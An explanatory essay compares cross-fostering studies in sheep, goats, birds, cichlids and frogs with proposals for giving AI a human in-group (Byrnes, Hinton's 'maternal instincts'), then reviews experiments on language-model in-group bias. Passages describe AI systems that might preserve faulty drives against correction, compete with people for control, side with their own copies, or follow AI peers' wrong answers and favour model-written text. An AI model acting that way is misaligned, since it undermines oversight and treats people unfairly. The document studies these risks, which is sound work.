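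Kendrick said the males would still sometimes mate with their own species, especially if they had no other option. Such a male, like the bittern that preferred his keeper, could have had a breeding record that looked normal.

Males raised by another species probably sought the company of its females for more than mating. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* reports that castration within two days of birth only slightly reduced males' preference for the company of the foster species. After a short course of testosterone, castrated males had the same mating preference as intact ones. Rearing had therefore shifted two preferences, one for company and one for mates, in the same direction.

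Fostering affected females less than males. The 2001 paper found that females significantly preferred the foster species for company and for mating, while Kendrick told his audience that they ended up choosing about equally between the two species. In both accounts, their choices differed greatly from those of the controls.

Moving the fostered animals into flocks of their own species hardly changed the males' preferences, even after three years (four, according to Kendrick's lecture). Within one to two years, though, the females preferred only their own species as mates. They kept some interest in the company of foster-species females, so their preference in companions had changed less completely than their preference in mates.

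The reason the sexes differed is still unknown. Kendrick saw no sign that mothers treated sons and daughters differently, and thinks that testosterone before birth prepares the male brain to be more strongly influenced by the mother. He also speculated to Discover that females may depend less on their earliest bond because they form more kinds of bond, with mates, other females and their own young. Neither explanation involves what the animal takes itself to be.

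Within two years, a female kid raised by a ewe prefers goats as mates, but her choice of company remains mixed. If Scientific American's phrase were right, she would have decided that she was a goat for mating but not fully for company.

### How an animal acts and whom it acts towards

Goats normally play and groom more than sheep do. Fostering made both habits more like those of the foster species, but did not change how the animals fought, browsed, climbed or called.

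These results, in which rearing changed play and grooming but not aggression, concern how an animal behaves. The case against a single picture concerns which animals it directs that behaviour at, so the results don't add to it. A goat raised by a ewe may have fought exactly as goats fight but picked every one of its fights with sheep. We therefore can't tell whom these animals treated as rivals from the fact that their aggression stayed typical of the species.

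Hand-reared animals often behave normally for their species but direct the behaviour at an unusual object. A bull may threaten a person side-on, for example, and a bittern may invite his keeper to sit on the eggs.

An animal's habits are also weak evidence of what it takes itself to be. Believing it was a sheep would not give a goat a sheep's voice. A lamb that plays a great deal may have learned this from a lively mother without any change in its view of itself, if it has one.

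### One picture and several thresholds

A defender of the single picture can accept all the results from the female sheep and goats and still reject the first premise. Suppose a female goat raised by a ewe has one representation of her own kind, which starts out 60 per cent sheep and 40 per cent goat. After a year or two among goats, it is 20 per cent sheep and 80 per cent goat. If she mates only with the species that has the larger share, her mating preference will switch completely from sheep to goats. If she divides her social interest in proportion to the shares, a fifth of it will still go to sheep. The numbers are invented, but a single representation could produce the same pattern the researchers found.

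Thresholds can even explain Lorenz's Muscovy drake, who lived among Muscovies but courted geese. His representation might have been 40 per cent goose, where courting geese required 30 per cent and preferring their company required 60. But if preferring the company of geese requires a larger share than courting them, no upbringing could produce a Muscovy drake that preferred the company of geese and courted Muscovies.

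*A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, a philosophical paper, explains a similar case differently. In its example, a mallard drake raised by greylag geese together with mallard siblings flocks with mallards and courts greylags. The paper proposes that he forms two schemas, or learned outlines of a type of object. He learns what a flock member is like from his siblings and what a mate is like from his foster mother. Learning from them in this way normally works well, although neither his mother nor his siblings are suitable mates.

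The two explanations predict different behavior in a drake raised by a duck of his own species among goslings. If he has two schemas, he should flock with geese and court ducks, but he couldn't do both if he had one representation and the thresholds just described. The four-way design that Verzijden and colleagues used on cichlids would supply such drakes and the three comparison groups.

Until someone does this, the single picture with thresholds remains possible, but it has lost most of its appeal, which was that people could see an animal court humans and infer whom it would befriend and fight. If each choice has its own threshold, that inference requires measuring the thresholds first. The name "my kind" would no longer fit well either. If a drake seeks company with ducks but courts geese, the representation behind both choices is closer to a record of the animals he has met than to a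 view about which of them he belongs with.

The thresholds would also have to differ between species. The drake courted the foster species but kept company with his own. The female sheep and goats reverted to courting their own species but kept some of their preference for foreign company.

### Tests that miss a shift

A more practical objection to the second premise is that when one preference appears to change and another doesn't, the researchers may have measured one well and the other badly.

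The female *Mbipia* show how easily this could happen. Their approaches to courting males depended very clearly on the species of their foster mother. The time they spent with each male in the same trials did not depend on it significantly, though the result was fairly close (P = 0.09). Approaches and time were two measures of the same visits, one noisier than the other. If the researchers had labelled the approaches "courtship" and the time "company", they could have mistakenly reported that a foster mother changes whom a female courts but not whom she keeps company with.

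An apparent dissociation is therefore more convincing when the test with the negative result has detected a shift in something else, as both *Mbipia* tests did, or when the two choices go in clearly opposite directions. The Muscovy drake, for example, ignored the geese he had grown up with for months, then pursued geese in spring. A poor test might miss a preference for geese as company, but it would not produce that behaviour. However, this evidence comes from only one bird.

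The sample of female sheep and goats is larger, and they had the same choice of animals before and after the move. However, their mating preference changed more than their social interest did, and no one knows how much change in one is equivalent to a given change in the other. The threshold explanation could therefore account for the results even if every measurement was perfect.

### Choices that shift together

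Some animals choose both companions and mates from the species that raised them, as they would if both choices depended on a single picture. Male sheep and goats raised by the other species preferred it for company and for mating, and still did after three years without it. Redhead drakes raised by canvasbacks also sought the company of canvasback females and courted them.

The strawberry poison frog of Panama is another candidate. Its populations differ in colour. Females tend to prefer males of their own colour, and territorial males are more aggressive to rivals of their own colour. Yang (2020), in *Divergent Mating Behavior and the Evolution of Reproductive Isolation*, swapped newly hatched tadpoles between red, green and blue pairs within a day of their mother moving them to water. Once the tadpoles had turned into frogs, they saw no other frogs until adulthood, when each chose between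 two males of different colours. Females preferred to court males of their foster mother's colour, and males were more aggressive to rivals of their foster mother's colour.

In these frogs, the choice of mate and the choice of rival both followed the mother, whereas in the cichlids the two choices differed. The way the young grow up may explain this. A mother frog carries each tadpole to its own small pool and feeds it there with unfertilised eggs, so a tadpole has no siblings to learn from, whereas the cichlids lived with their siblings for eight months. But the evidence from the frogs is thin. Yang had seven cross-fostered animals of each sex and, as in the *Mbipia* study, tested each choice in only one sex. The frogs also belonged to one species and differed only in colour, and an animal that learns which colour to court has not necessarily learned to recognise a species.

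Choices that shift together are weaker evidence than they seem that a single picture guides them all. A male lamb could form one memory that guides his choice of company and another that guides his choice of mates. If he formed both from the same nanny goat, both would lead him to goats. A single picture and separate memories therefore predict the same result whenever one animal is the model for every choice, as is usually the case in nature and in most fostering experiments.

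The single-picture and separate-picture accounts predict different results only when the animals that serve as models differ, as with a foreign mother and familiar siblings, or when the animal's company changes later. In those conditions, the female sheep and goats, the Muscovy drake and probably *Astatotilapia burtoni* all changed in one respect more than in another. Each case has a weakness. A threshold might explain the sheep and goat result, the Muscovy result comes from a single bird, and the *A. burtoni* females behaved oddly. But the weaknesses differ, and all of these cases would have to be misleading if one picture governed every choice equally.

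The table shows what is known about whom each group of animals turned to. Researchers did not test all four relations in any group, and nobody has tested whether any of these animals counts itself as a member of a kind.

| Animals | Care and safety | Company | Courtship | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz's jackdaw | Not reported | Hooded crows | Humans | Not reported |
| Lorenz's Muscovy drake, raised by geese | Not tested | Own species | Geese | Not reported |
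| Male lambs and kids raised in mixed pairs | Not tested | Shifted towards pen-mate's species, then back | Not tested | Not tested |
| Male sheep and goats with foster mothers | Foster mother | Foster species, for at least three years | Foster species, for at least three years | Not tested |
| Female sheep and goats with foster mothers | Foster mother | Shifted towards foster species; some interest remained | Shifted towards foster species, then own species only | Not tested |
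| *Mbipia* females | Not tested | Not tested | Mother's species, whatever the siblings | Not tested |
| *Mbipia* males | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Shifted with siblings' species, whatever the mother |
| *Pundamilia* males with foster mothers and own-species siblings | Not tested | Not tested | No shift towards foster species | Own species |
| Female poison frogs with foster mothers | Not tested | Not tested | Foster mother's colour | Not tested |
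| Male poison frogs with foster mothers | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Foster mother's colour |
| Great tits raised by blue tits | Not tested | Blue tits | Some refused their own species | Both species |

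## Which of these relations an artificial mind's in-group would need

Rearing can change whom an animal courts more than it changes whom the animal keeps company with. Some people hope that an artificial mind raised among humans would treat them as its own kind, and it too might do so in one respect and not in another. A useful starting point for finding out which respect matters is what social psychologists call an in-group, meaning those whom someone treats as "us" and favours in trust, help or the division of goods.

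An in-group can be a family or a nation, but it can also be based on much less. *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) tested whether people would favour their own group when they had nothing to gain and no grudge against the other group. According to FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect*, the participants were 14 and 15 years old, and Rabbie and Horwitz had already asked a similar question in 1969.

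*The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research* (Otten, 2016) describes experiments in which researchers told each participant that he or she belonged with the people who preferred paintings by, say, Klee rather than Kandinsky. The members of a group never met. Each participant then divided rewards between anonymous members of the two groups. Fairness strongly influenced these choices, but participants still favoured their own group. Some accepted a smaller reward for their own group to give it a bigger lead, for example by giving it 11 points and the other group 9 instead of 12 and 11. In later experiments, people showed about as much favouritism when the researchers openly assigned the groups at random.

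Tajfel and colleagues reported that people favoured their own group when assigning penalties as well as rewards. Otten's review of later research finds that a group label alone has no reliable effect when people hand out punishments or bad reports. The label makes people more generous to their own group but doesn't make them hostile to the other.

### Belonging, favour, trust and concern

The word "in-group" covers at least four things. Belonging to a group means classing oneself with its members. Favouring them means giving them more than one gives others. Trusting them means relying on what they say or do, and being concerned for them means wanting them to do well for their own sake.

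Even in people, favouring a group does not require belonging to it. In an experiment that Otten describes, Pinter and Greenwald had some participants memorise the names of one group's members without joining either group. These participants favoured that group about as much as others favoured groups they had been told they belonged to.

A machine would be easy to fool if its trust in humans depended on group labels, as young children's trust can. MacDonald and colleagues put pre-school children in a minimal group and showed them a video of two people naming familiar objects, one correctly and one incorrectly. When both people belonged to the child's own group, children usually trusted the accurate one to name a new object. When the accurate one came from the other group, children trusted that person no more than the inaccurate member of their own group.

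Concern for someone is different from trusting or favoring them. A father may love his two-year-old more than anyone and still not trust her with scissors. A teenager who gives two extra points to an anonymous fan of Klee might not feel sorry to hear that the fan had fallen ill.

### The hopeful argument

People have instincts that often make them kind to their own. The hopeful argument is that a machine with the same instincts, raised among humans, would come to count humans as its own and so be kind to them.

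Steven Byrnes has developed a more careful version. He studies the safety of a hypothetical "brain-like AGI", an artificial general intelligence that would learn much as the human brain does. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12: two paths forward*, last revised in January 2026, he suggests that researchers work out how human social instincts operate, leave out the worst, such as the lust for power, and build the rest into the machine. These instincts and a suitable life experience should together produce good motives. He cites a 2017 paper by Jilk and colleagues that proposes raising such a machine in a loving human family.

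Byrnes doesn't think a loving family would be enough without the instincts. He notes that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees kindly, and that in some cases somebody lost a limb. He also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine would respond to loving parents only if its designers had built that response in. Yudkowsky wrote that what a machine needs in order to learn from its surroundings is "not sneezed in, it's not imprinted, it's not absorbed by magical contagion".

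A keeper may treat a gosling and a curlew with equal kindness, but Lorenz's birds suggest that only the gosling has an instinct that responds to it.

"Counting humans as its own" could mean any of five things.

| Humans' role | What the machine would do | Would it have to class itself with humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Caregivers | Turn to particular people for help and safety | No |
| Companions | Seek out human company | No |
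| Rivals | Compete with humans for position | No |
| Fellow members of a kind | Put itself and humans in one category | Yes |
| Objects of concern | Want humans to fare well | No |

Each of these versions can work only if designers can build the instinct, growing up among humans directs it at humans, and a machine with that instinct then treats people well.

### Caregivers, companions and rivals

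An artificial mind attached to its trainers as caregivers might protest whenever they left and still do nothing for their good or anyone else's. Bottle-fed lambs become attached to the person who feeds and strokes them, and engineers might be able to make a machine seek out its trainers in a similar way. But a lamb runs to its keeper for its own benefit. It doesn't care whether she has eaten or slept, and it takes no special interest in her neighbours.

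A preference for human company might be easy to create in a machine, since Price and Tomlinson's lambs came to like goats in general after growing up with just one. But the lambs lost this preference within months of moving in with other sheep, and a machine that left its trainers to work mainly with other machines might lose it too. Byrnes has a similar worry about brain-like AGI. Because it would never stop learning, he compares it to a child who grows up, moves to a distant city and settles into whatever habits work there.

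One can also like someone's company without caring what happens to them. Zebrafish may benefit from swimming with flying barbs partly because predators attack the barbs first.

An upbringing among humans could lead a machine to treat people as rivals, which nobody wants. Fostered tits fought the species that had raised them, and hand-reared bulls threaten people. If designers copied every human social instinct into a machine and relied on upbringing to direct them all at humans, the machine might direct rivalry at people too.

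Byrnes would leave out rivalry. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he proposes that people have one drive that makes an enemy's suffering pleasant and another that makes them want to pick fights. He thinks an AGI can and should do without both. But an AGI without these drives could still have other reasons to fight. A blue tit fights a great tit over a nest hole because both need the hole. A machine might similarly compete with people for electricity or control without any drive to fight them.

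### Fellow members of a kind

A machine that classed itself as human might still not favour humans. People will favour even a group they joined at random, and Otten reviews evidence that they do so because they extend their good opinion of themselves to it. If that is the only reason, a machine with no opinion of itself would not favour humans just because it classed itself as one.

People also limit how much they favour members of their own group. When Harvey and Bourhis let participants divide play money between themselves, their own group and another group, participants kept the most for themselves and gave more of the rest to their own group than to the other. People also steal from others whom they recognise as human.

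Another problem is that the machine's belief that it is human would be false. A capable machine could easily discover that it runs on computer chips, and if its good behaviour depended on that belief, it might stop behaving well.

Designers could avoid this by giving the machine a wider group it really belongs to, such as the staff of a hospital. Greenaway and colleagues, whose work Otten also describes, asked people to build an object from instructions. They built it better when they thought the instructions came from a member of their own group, but the difference shrank when the researchers introduced a category that included both groups. This is some evidence that a shared category helps people work together on a small task, but it doesn't show whether one would make a powerful member of the group protect a weak one.

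### Concern without kinship

Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, suggests how concern for others might work in the human brain. Suppose Maya sees her friend Tom burn his hand. A signal deep in her brain marks that she is thinking about a person, a setting registers him as a friend rather than an enemy, and her level of arousal reflects how much he matters to her. His pain therefore feels bad to her and his relief feels good, which gives her a reason to fetch cold water. If the setting registered him as an enemy, his pain would feel good. Byrnes calls the friendly case "Sympathy Reward". He thinks love, lust, play and loneliness each depend on other circuits, so a machine could in principle have sympathy without them.

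Maya never has to classify herself in this process. Byrnes thinks people have inborn detectors for things like faces, gaits, speech and soft touch, and that these help trigger the signal. In Maya, the detectors pick out her own species, but a machine with the same detectors could use them to recognize humans just as well. Byrnes expects engineers could build them with ordinary machine-learning methods.

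Making the machine's concern cover the right beings would be harder. It might ignore some people, or waste effort on the welfare of things that can't suffer, such as teddy bears. It would also have a motive to ignore people, because someone who finds another's suffering unpleasant can get relief by looking away. People also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, or not really a person, or is doing fine. A machine with the same circuit that had to answer a hospital's complaints might stop reading them because that was the quickest way to feel better.

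Sympathy could go wrong even if it covered everybody. Byrnes warns that a powerful machine that only wanted people to feel good might strap them to tables and give them heroin. He thinks people have a second drive that counters this, "Approval Reward", which makes it pleasant when others think well of us and can develop into pride in being honest or respecting other people's wishes.

However, approval may restrain people only because they might get caught, and a machine far more capable than any human would have little to fear. After long deliberation, Byrnes concluded that motives like pride in one's honesty can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only with the right kind of design, which he doesn't yet know how to code.

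The concern version therefore still lacks a working design. But it has the right aim, people's welfare, which the caregiver and companion versions do not. Unlike the membership version, it also doesn't depend on what the machine thinks it is.

### Hinton's maternal machines

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, proposed in August 2025 that researchers build "maternal instincts" into AI. As Egan reports in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton doesn't believe people can keep control of systems much smarter than themselves by making them submissive. He argued that such systems would soon try to stay alive and gain more control, so they need to care about people. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

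Hinton has since repeated the idea in an interview described by Zhao (2025), saying that "we are the babies, and the AI is the mother". In Lorenz's terms, humans would be the machine's child-companions. This reverses the usual argument from upbringing, in which humans are the parents.

The proposal doesn't require the machine to think it is human. Hinton calls AI systems "alien beings" (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*). Animals also care for young of other species, as when warblers feed young cowbirds. A commenter in the online forum discussion *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* gives housecats as the closest existing example of a weaker creature getting a much more intelligent one to serve it, partly by exploiting human maternal instincts.

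Cats live well, but their owners decide whether they go outside, whether they breed and when a vet should put them down. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li raised a similar objection at the conference where Hinton spoke, calling for AI that preserves "human dignity and human agency". A good mother overrules her baby many times a day, so a machine could be an excellent mother and still leave adults with very little say over their lives.

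Maternal care is also selective. Lorenz's mallard rescued a Muscovy duckling and then attacked it, and Grandin's gentlest cow became dangerous to people once she had a calf. A maternal machine would have to treat every human as its young, because it might be dangerous to any human it left out.

The machine would also have to keep caring indefinitely. A mother cichlid can stop after a few weeks because her young grow up, but humans would always need the machine's goodwill.

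TechCentral.ie (2026) endorses the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal instincts depend on chemistry and physiology that computers don't have. According to the article, a machine could at best simulate caring and might behave differently when its incentives changed. Oxytocin does help ewes and lambs bond, but that doesn't show that a hormone is the only way to form such a bond. The more serious problem is that nobody has built a substitute, and Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to. In September 2026, as Ma reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he said that present systems' main concern was achieving whatever goal people gave them.

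Other AI researchers accept part of the proposal. Yann LeCun, quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, calls it a simplified version of his own plan to build machines that can pursue only the objectives people give them, within fixed limits. He considers these limits equivalent to instincts and thinks the two essential ones are empathy and submission to humans. Hinton also hopes for empathy but expects submission to fail. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI alignment company Softmax, would rather build collaborative relationships between humans and AI, which sounds more like companionship than motherhood.

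*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) argues that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother. People learn from others what hurts and how to be good to someone, accepting these lessons unconditionally at first and refining them later through experience. The paper also proposes that care should come before the machine's own reward, so that no goal could become valuable enough to justify harming the people in its care. This would give the machine an upbringing as well as an instinct, and the paper specifies more exactly than Hinton does what that instinct would have to achieve.

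### A preference that outlives its use

Hinton expects that a machine with maternal instincts would keep them even if it could rewrite its own code, since most mothers wouldn't choose to stop caring about their children. That would be reassuring if its designers had got the instincts right, but a machine might be just as unwilling to give up a faulty instinct.

Mate preference matters for artificial minds only as an example of this danger. Rams normally learn to prefer ewes, but the same learning process led rams raised by goats to prefer goats, and they still did after three years among sheep.

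Something similar could happen to a machine trained to give answers that people rate highly. If the raters prefer confident answers, the machine might still sound confident years later, even to a doctor who needs to know when an answer is uncertain. A lasting preference is therefore worth having only if it was the right one to begin with.

### Three hard cases

A machine could be attached to the engineers who trained it and indifferent to everyone else. It would warn them when they were overworked and keep their secrets. If asked to cut a hospital's costs, it would close the emergency ward without considering the patients, unless one of the engineers was among them. Someone who saw it only in the laboratory would say that it had taken humans as its in-group, when it had taken only those engineers.

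Designers could produce such a machine on purpose. Byrnes points out that they could choose whose approval an AGI wants, whereas parents can't choose whom their teenagers admire. He also doubts that wanting a particular person's approval would make the machine honest, because seeming honest might work just as well. Whoever chose the people whose approval it wanted would have a great deal of power, and everyone else would depend on the goodwill of a few.

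A machine might know that it isn't human, feel no more at home with people than with objects, and not seek them out when it has nothing to do. It might still want people to fare well, including those it has never met, and leave them to run their own lives. Such a machine would fail any test of belonging, but most people would be very glad to have it. Similarly, a vet can treat a horse well without thinking she is a horse or even enjoying the company of horses.

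The last machine sincerely classes itself as human. It wants a career, savings and the respect of its neighbours, as many humans do. It competes for them legally and is about as considerate as the average ambitious person. Such competition does limited harm among people of similar ability, because nobody wins everything. But this machine can do a thousand jobs at once and never sleeps, so it wins nearly every contract it bids for and can leave most people with nothing to live on, even without hating anyone.

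Seeing itself as human is neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to be safe. Attachment and a liking for company don't help much unless they come with concern. People most need a machine to care about humans in general, including strangers, and to respect their choices. Some trust in people would also help, because a machine that never believed them when they said it was making a mistake would be hard to correct.

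### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Byrnes, who has speculated about how geese imprint, warns in a comment on *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 13: symbol grounding* that imprinting may have nothing in common with the bonds of human families. An argument that extends from geese to people and then to machines is weaker still, because people and machines differ in several important ways.

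A machine has no evolved template for its own kind, so nothing like the cowbirds' chatter would draw it away from humans to other machines. It would also have no inborn bias towards humans unless its designers supplied one.

A machine also has no fixed sensitive period. Engineers can retrain it at any age, so the effects of its early training, good or bad, may not last. Byrnes thinks early experience could still matter a great deal if the machine soon took irreversible actions or changed its own code to preserve its first desires.

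A machine's childhood might also be very short. Byrnes estimates that if a brain-like AGI ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it could go through twenty years of experience in about a week. Thousands of hours of conversation with people would then take up nearly all of its training time, and companies in a hurry would be tempted to skip them. He suggests that it might learn mostly from sped-up videos of people instead. Hand-reared lambs become attached to keepers who are physically present, so hand-rearing provides little evidence about whether learning from video would work.

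Machines can have exact copies, which no fostered animal has. If a machine chose its associates by comparing them with itself, as cowbirds may do with their plumage, a copy would match perfectly and a human hardly at all. Even without this comparison, being a copy of the same program is at least as good a group label as a shared taste for Klee's paintings. A machine could therefore grow up among humans and like them, yet still side with its copies when the two conflicted. It wouldn't necessarily do so, since fostered tits fight their own species as readily as other tits do, and copies with different tasks might compete. Experiments can test whether existing language models favour their own kind.

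Finally, people would choose a machine's motives. Natural selection gave geese motives that helped them leave descendants, and a person who hand-rears a gosling has to work with those. A machine's designers could leave out rivalry and put in concern for strangers. But they would be competing with one another, and Byrnes expects pressure to replace generous machines with ruthless and selfish ones.

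## What experiments on language models show about in-group preference

Language models are AI systems that read and write text. A company first trains a model to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and then trains it further to give better answers. The model has no caregiver or nest mates. None of the experiments described here is a fostering experiment, because none compared models that differed only in which others they had interacted with.

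These experiments also measure only a model's outputs, such as how it divides ten points, whose answer it adopts or which of two texts it picks. None of these choices shows that the model is attached to anyone.

A model might favor AI over humans because it favors a familiar style of writing, responds to a label in the prompt (the text the researcher gives it), or repeats a pattern it learned in training. So even a steady preference for AI would not show that the model classifies itself as one.

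### Dividing points

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the minimal-group experiment for 64 agents run by language models, divided into two groups. In each trial, one agent chose among 13 ways of dividing points between two recipients, where giving one more meant giving the other less. The agents tended to choose options near the middle when both recipients came from the same group, but shifted towards options that favoured their own group when the recipients came from different groups.

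When the researchers then described the other group as entirely human, the agents stopped favouring their own group and chose near the middle again. But the bias could return when an agent doubted that the others were human.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models picked up group bias from human writing, and also learned a norm about people that limits this bias when they believe they are dealing with people. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) offer some support for the first part in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They gave 77 models the beginnings of sentences, such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants, favoured the group called "we". A base model can write as anyone, so it was probably continuing the sentence as a human writer would rather than favouring other machines.

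The even division between agents and humans is harder to interpret. The agents may have counted humans as members of their own group, or they may have followed a rule about treating people fairly. Researchers could learn more by asking an agent to divide points between a human and an agent from the other group. An agent following only the fairness rule should still split the points evenly, while one that counts humans as its own should favour the human. However, training to put people first could also lead an agent to favour the human.

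Wang and colleagues' agents could not keep the points they gave away. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, found that the option to keep points strongly affects how much agents favour their own group. Chen asked agents in groups with arbitrary names to divide ten points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had only the labels to go on, it gave its own group's member an average of 9.6 points more than the other group's member. When it could also keep points for itself, the gap fell to 2.3 points. Of the 15 OpenAI models Chen tested, 12 had strongly favoured their own group, and the gap shrank in all 12.

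When giving left the agents with less for themselves, what they had seen others do mattered more than group labels. Most of the models strongly favoured their own group after ten rounds in which its members had favoured one another. To find out why, Chen replaced the real record of those rounds with invented ones. If the record showed everyone dividing points evenly, the agents showed little or no favouritism. If it showed their own group being generous to the other group, all 15 models favoured the other group. The 11 stronger models also gave more to an outsider who had been generous to them than to a member of their own group who had been stingy.

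Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to the behaviour they had observed, not acting on an attachment to their group. An agent must keep track of which group it is in to do this, but the prompt supplies that information. Similarly, a new clerk who is told she works in sales may copy the sales staff without being fond of them.

The agents did not always favour the group they said they preferred. In one part of the experiment, Chen gave agents a scripted future in which they had moved to another group. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini still said they preferred the old group in 79 to 89 per cent of cases, but they favoured members of the new group when dividing points between strangers. Asking a model which group it belongs to may therefore be a poor way to predict which group it will favour, just as the flock a drake joins is a poor guide to which birds it will court.

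Some of the newest models favoured neither group in the ordinary version of the game. GPT-6 Astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also split them almost evenly. But after reading an invented record in which each group favoured itself, Astra and Sonnet favoured their own group by more than five points. Opus barely favoured its own group after reading that record, but when the record showed members of its group favouring the other group, it did the same.

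The size of these effects depends on the wording of the prompt. When Chen rewrote the instructions in plain prose, the effect of past rounds disappeared in some of the smaller models. All the agents in these games were AI systems, so the results don't show how models would treat people.

### Whose answer a model follows

A model could divide points fairly and still trust one group's answers more than another's. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested this with 12 openly available models on nine tasks, ranging from comparing the lengths of lines to solving logic puzzles. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it got the same question again in a new conversation, along with the answers of seven other participants. The researchers had scripted all seven to give the same wrong answer.

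When the participants had no labels, the models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3 per cent of trials. The researchers then told each model which group it belonged to and labelled the participants.

| The model's group and the other group | Switched when its own group was wrong | Switched when the other group was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
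| Its own model family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The models followed other AI assistants more often than they followed unlabelled participants. They discounted GPT models and members of the other colour group, but did not significantly discount humans. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the models to take people seriously, or that the models may have assumed the unlabelled participants were human too, in which case the label "human" would have added little information.

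The colours had no meaning, yet they divided the models' trust more sharply than the difference between AI and humans did, so the results probably don't reflect a deep sense of being an AI. The models may have learned from human writing that people believe insiders and doubt outsiders, and applied this to whatever groups the prompt named.

A model might also follow AI assistants because the label suggests they are good at multiple-choice questions. Soffer and colleagues did not test this directly, but they tested another label that suggests reliability. They described the participants as "safety-aligned" or not, without saying whether the model itself was. The models followed the wrong answer in 19.6 per cent of trials when the participants had the credential and 6.2 per cent when they lacked it. So a flattering description can make models follow participants more often even without a shared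 group. This can't explain the results with colours, though, because swapping blue and green made almost no difference.

In another version of the experiment, one participant gave the right answer. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on people, a single dissenter made it much easier to resist the majority. A dissenter from the same group as the majority did not help these models. When the model's own group was wrong and the dissenter was an outsider, the models followed the wrong answer even more often, in an average of 21.4 per cent of trials across the three kinds of group. The increase was smallest, but still present, when the dissenter was a human among AI assistants. If several AI reviewers at a company approve faulty software, a human's correct objection could therefore make another model more likely to approve it too.

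Asking the models to explain their reasoning before they answered greatly weakened these effects. They then followed members of their own group in an average of 8.1 per cent of trials and members of the other group in 5.6 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for unlabelled participants. Neither group's rate differed significantly from the unlabelled rate, and only the colours still had a small effect. Soffer and colleagues warn that companies often limit reasoning to save money, which could bring the bias back.

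They also acknowledge not knowing how a model represents the sentence that assigns it to a group. The model may do something like classify itself as a member, or it may only associate the label with the answer it predicts is correct.

### A taste for model-written text

A model can also favour other models when it isn't told which text a model wrote. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own descriptions of the same items. They then showed each model a human description and a model's description side by side, without authors' names, and asked it to choose which item to recommend.

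The researchers had 13 people make similar choices, in case the models' descriptions were simply better. These are the results for descriptions by GPT-4.

| Item | Models that chose GPT-4's description | People who chose GPT-4's description |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The models chose GPT-4's writing more often than people did, especially when it described products. Laurito and colleagues call this a bias against humans. But only six people judged each kind of item, and for films described by the older GPT-3.5, people and models chose GPT-3.5's version about equally often. The order of the descriptions also tended to affect the models' choices, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

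Such a bias could do harm whatever its cause. If an employer uses a model to sort job applications, an applicant who writes her own letter may lose to one who pays for a model's help, whether or not the sorting model can identify which letter a model wrote.

The same five models wrote the descriptions and chose between them, so the experiment can also test whether each model favoured its own writing. Žatuchin (2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. A model that recognised its own writing and favoured it for that reason should have chosen its own descriptions more often than the other four models chose them, after allowing for how attractive each model's writing was in general.

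Žatuchin found no clear sign that models prefer their own descriptions. Models chose their own 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95 per cent interval −0.8 to 4.6). The study would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points, but could easily have missed one of two or three. Five models each described three kinds of item, and only four of the resulting 15 sets of descriptions were chosen most often by the model that wrote them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which come from the same company, showed no particular preference for each other's descriptions either.

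Žatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business. But the analysis uses the original researchers' public data, so others can check it.

Other experiments have found that models do favour their own work. Research by Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found that a model screening job applicants may prefer résumés it has written itself (University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, 2026). Žatuchin also reviews experiments in which models scored the work of related models roughly 3 to 12 points higher than would otherwise be expected. The reanalysis covers five older models and a different task, so these results don't contradict it.

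A model may still prefer its own writing without recognising it. Žatuchin cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that models give higher scores to text that is easy for them to predict, whoever wrote it. A model's own sentences are usually among the easiest for it to predict. The dyed cowbirds pose a similar problem, because they may have liked black feathers only because they saw them every day.

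In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models judged selections made by themselves and by other models. When they did not know who had made each selection, most models appeared to prefer their own, but this preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. The researchers then labelled selections as the judge's own or as someone else's, whether or not this was true. Most commonly, a model gave higher scores to selections labelled as its own and lower scores to those labelled as someone else's.

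The label "AI" seems to have the opposite effect. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports an experiment in which people and 13 models judged literary passages. Both groups judged a passage more favourably if they believed a person had written it, and the bias was stronger in the models. The bias remained when the researchers used the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

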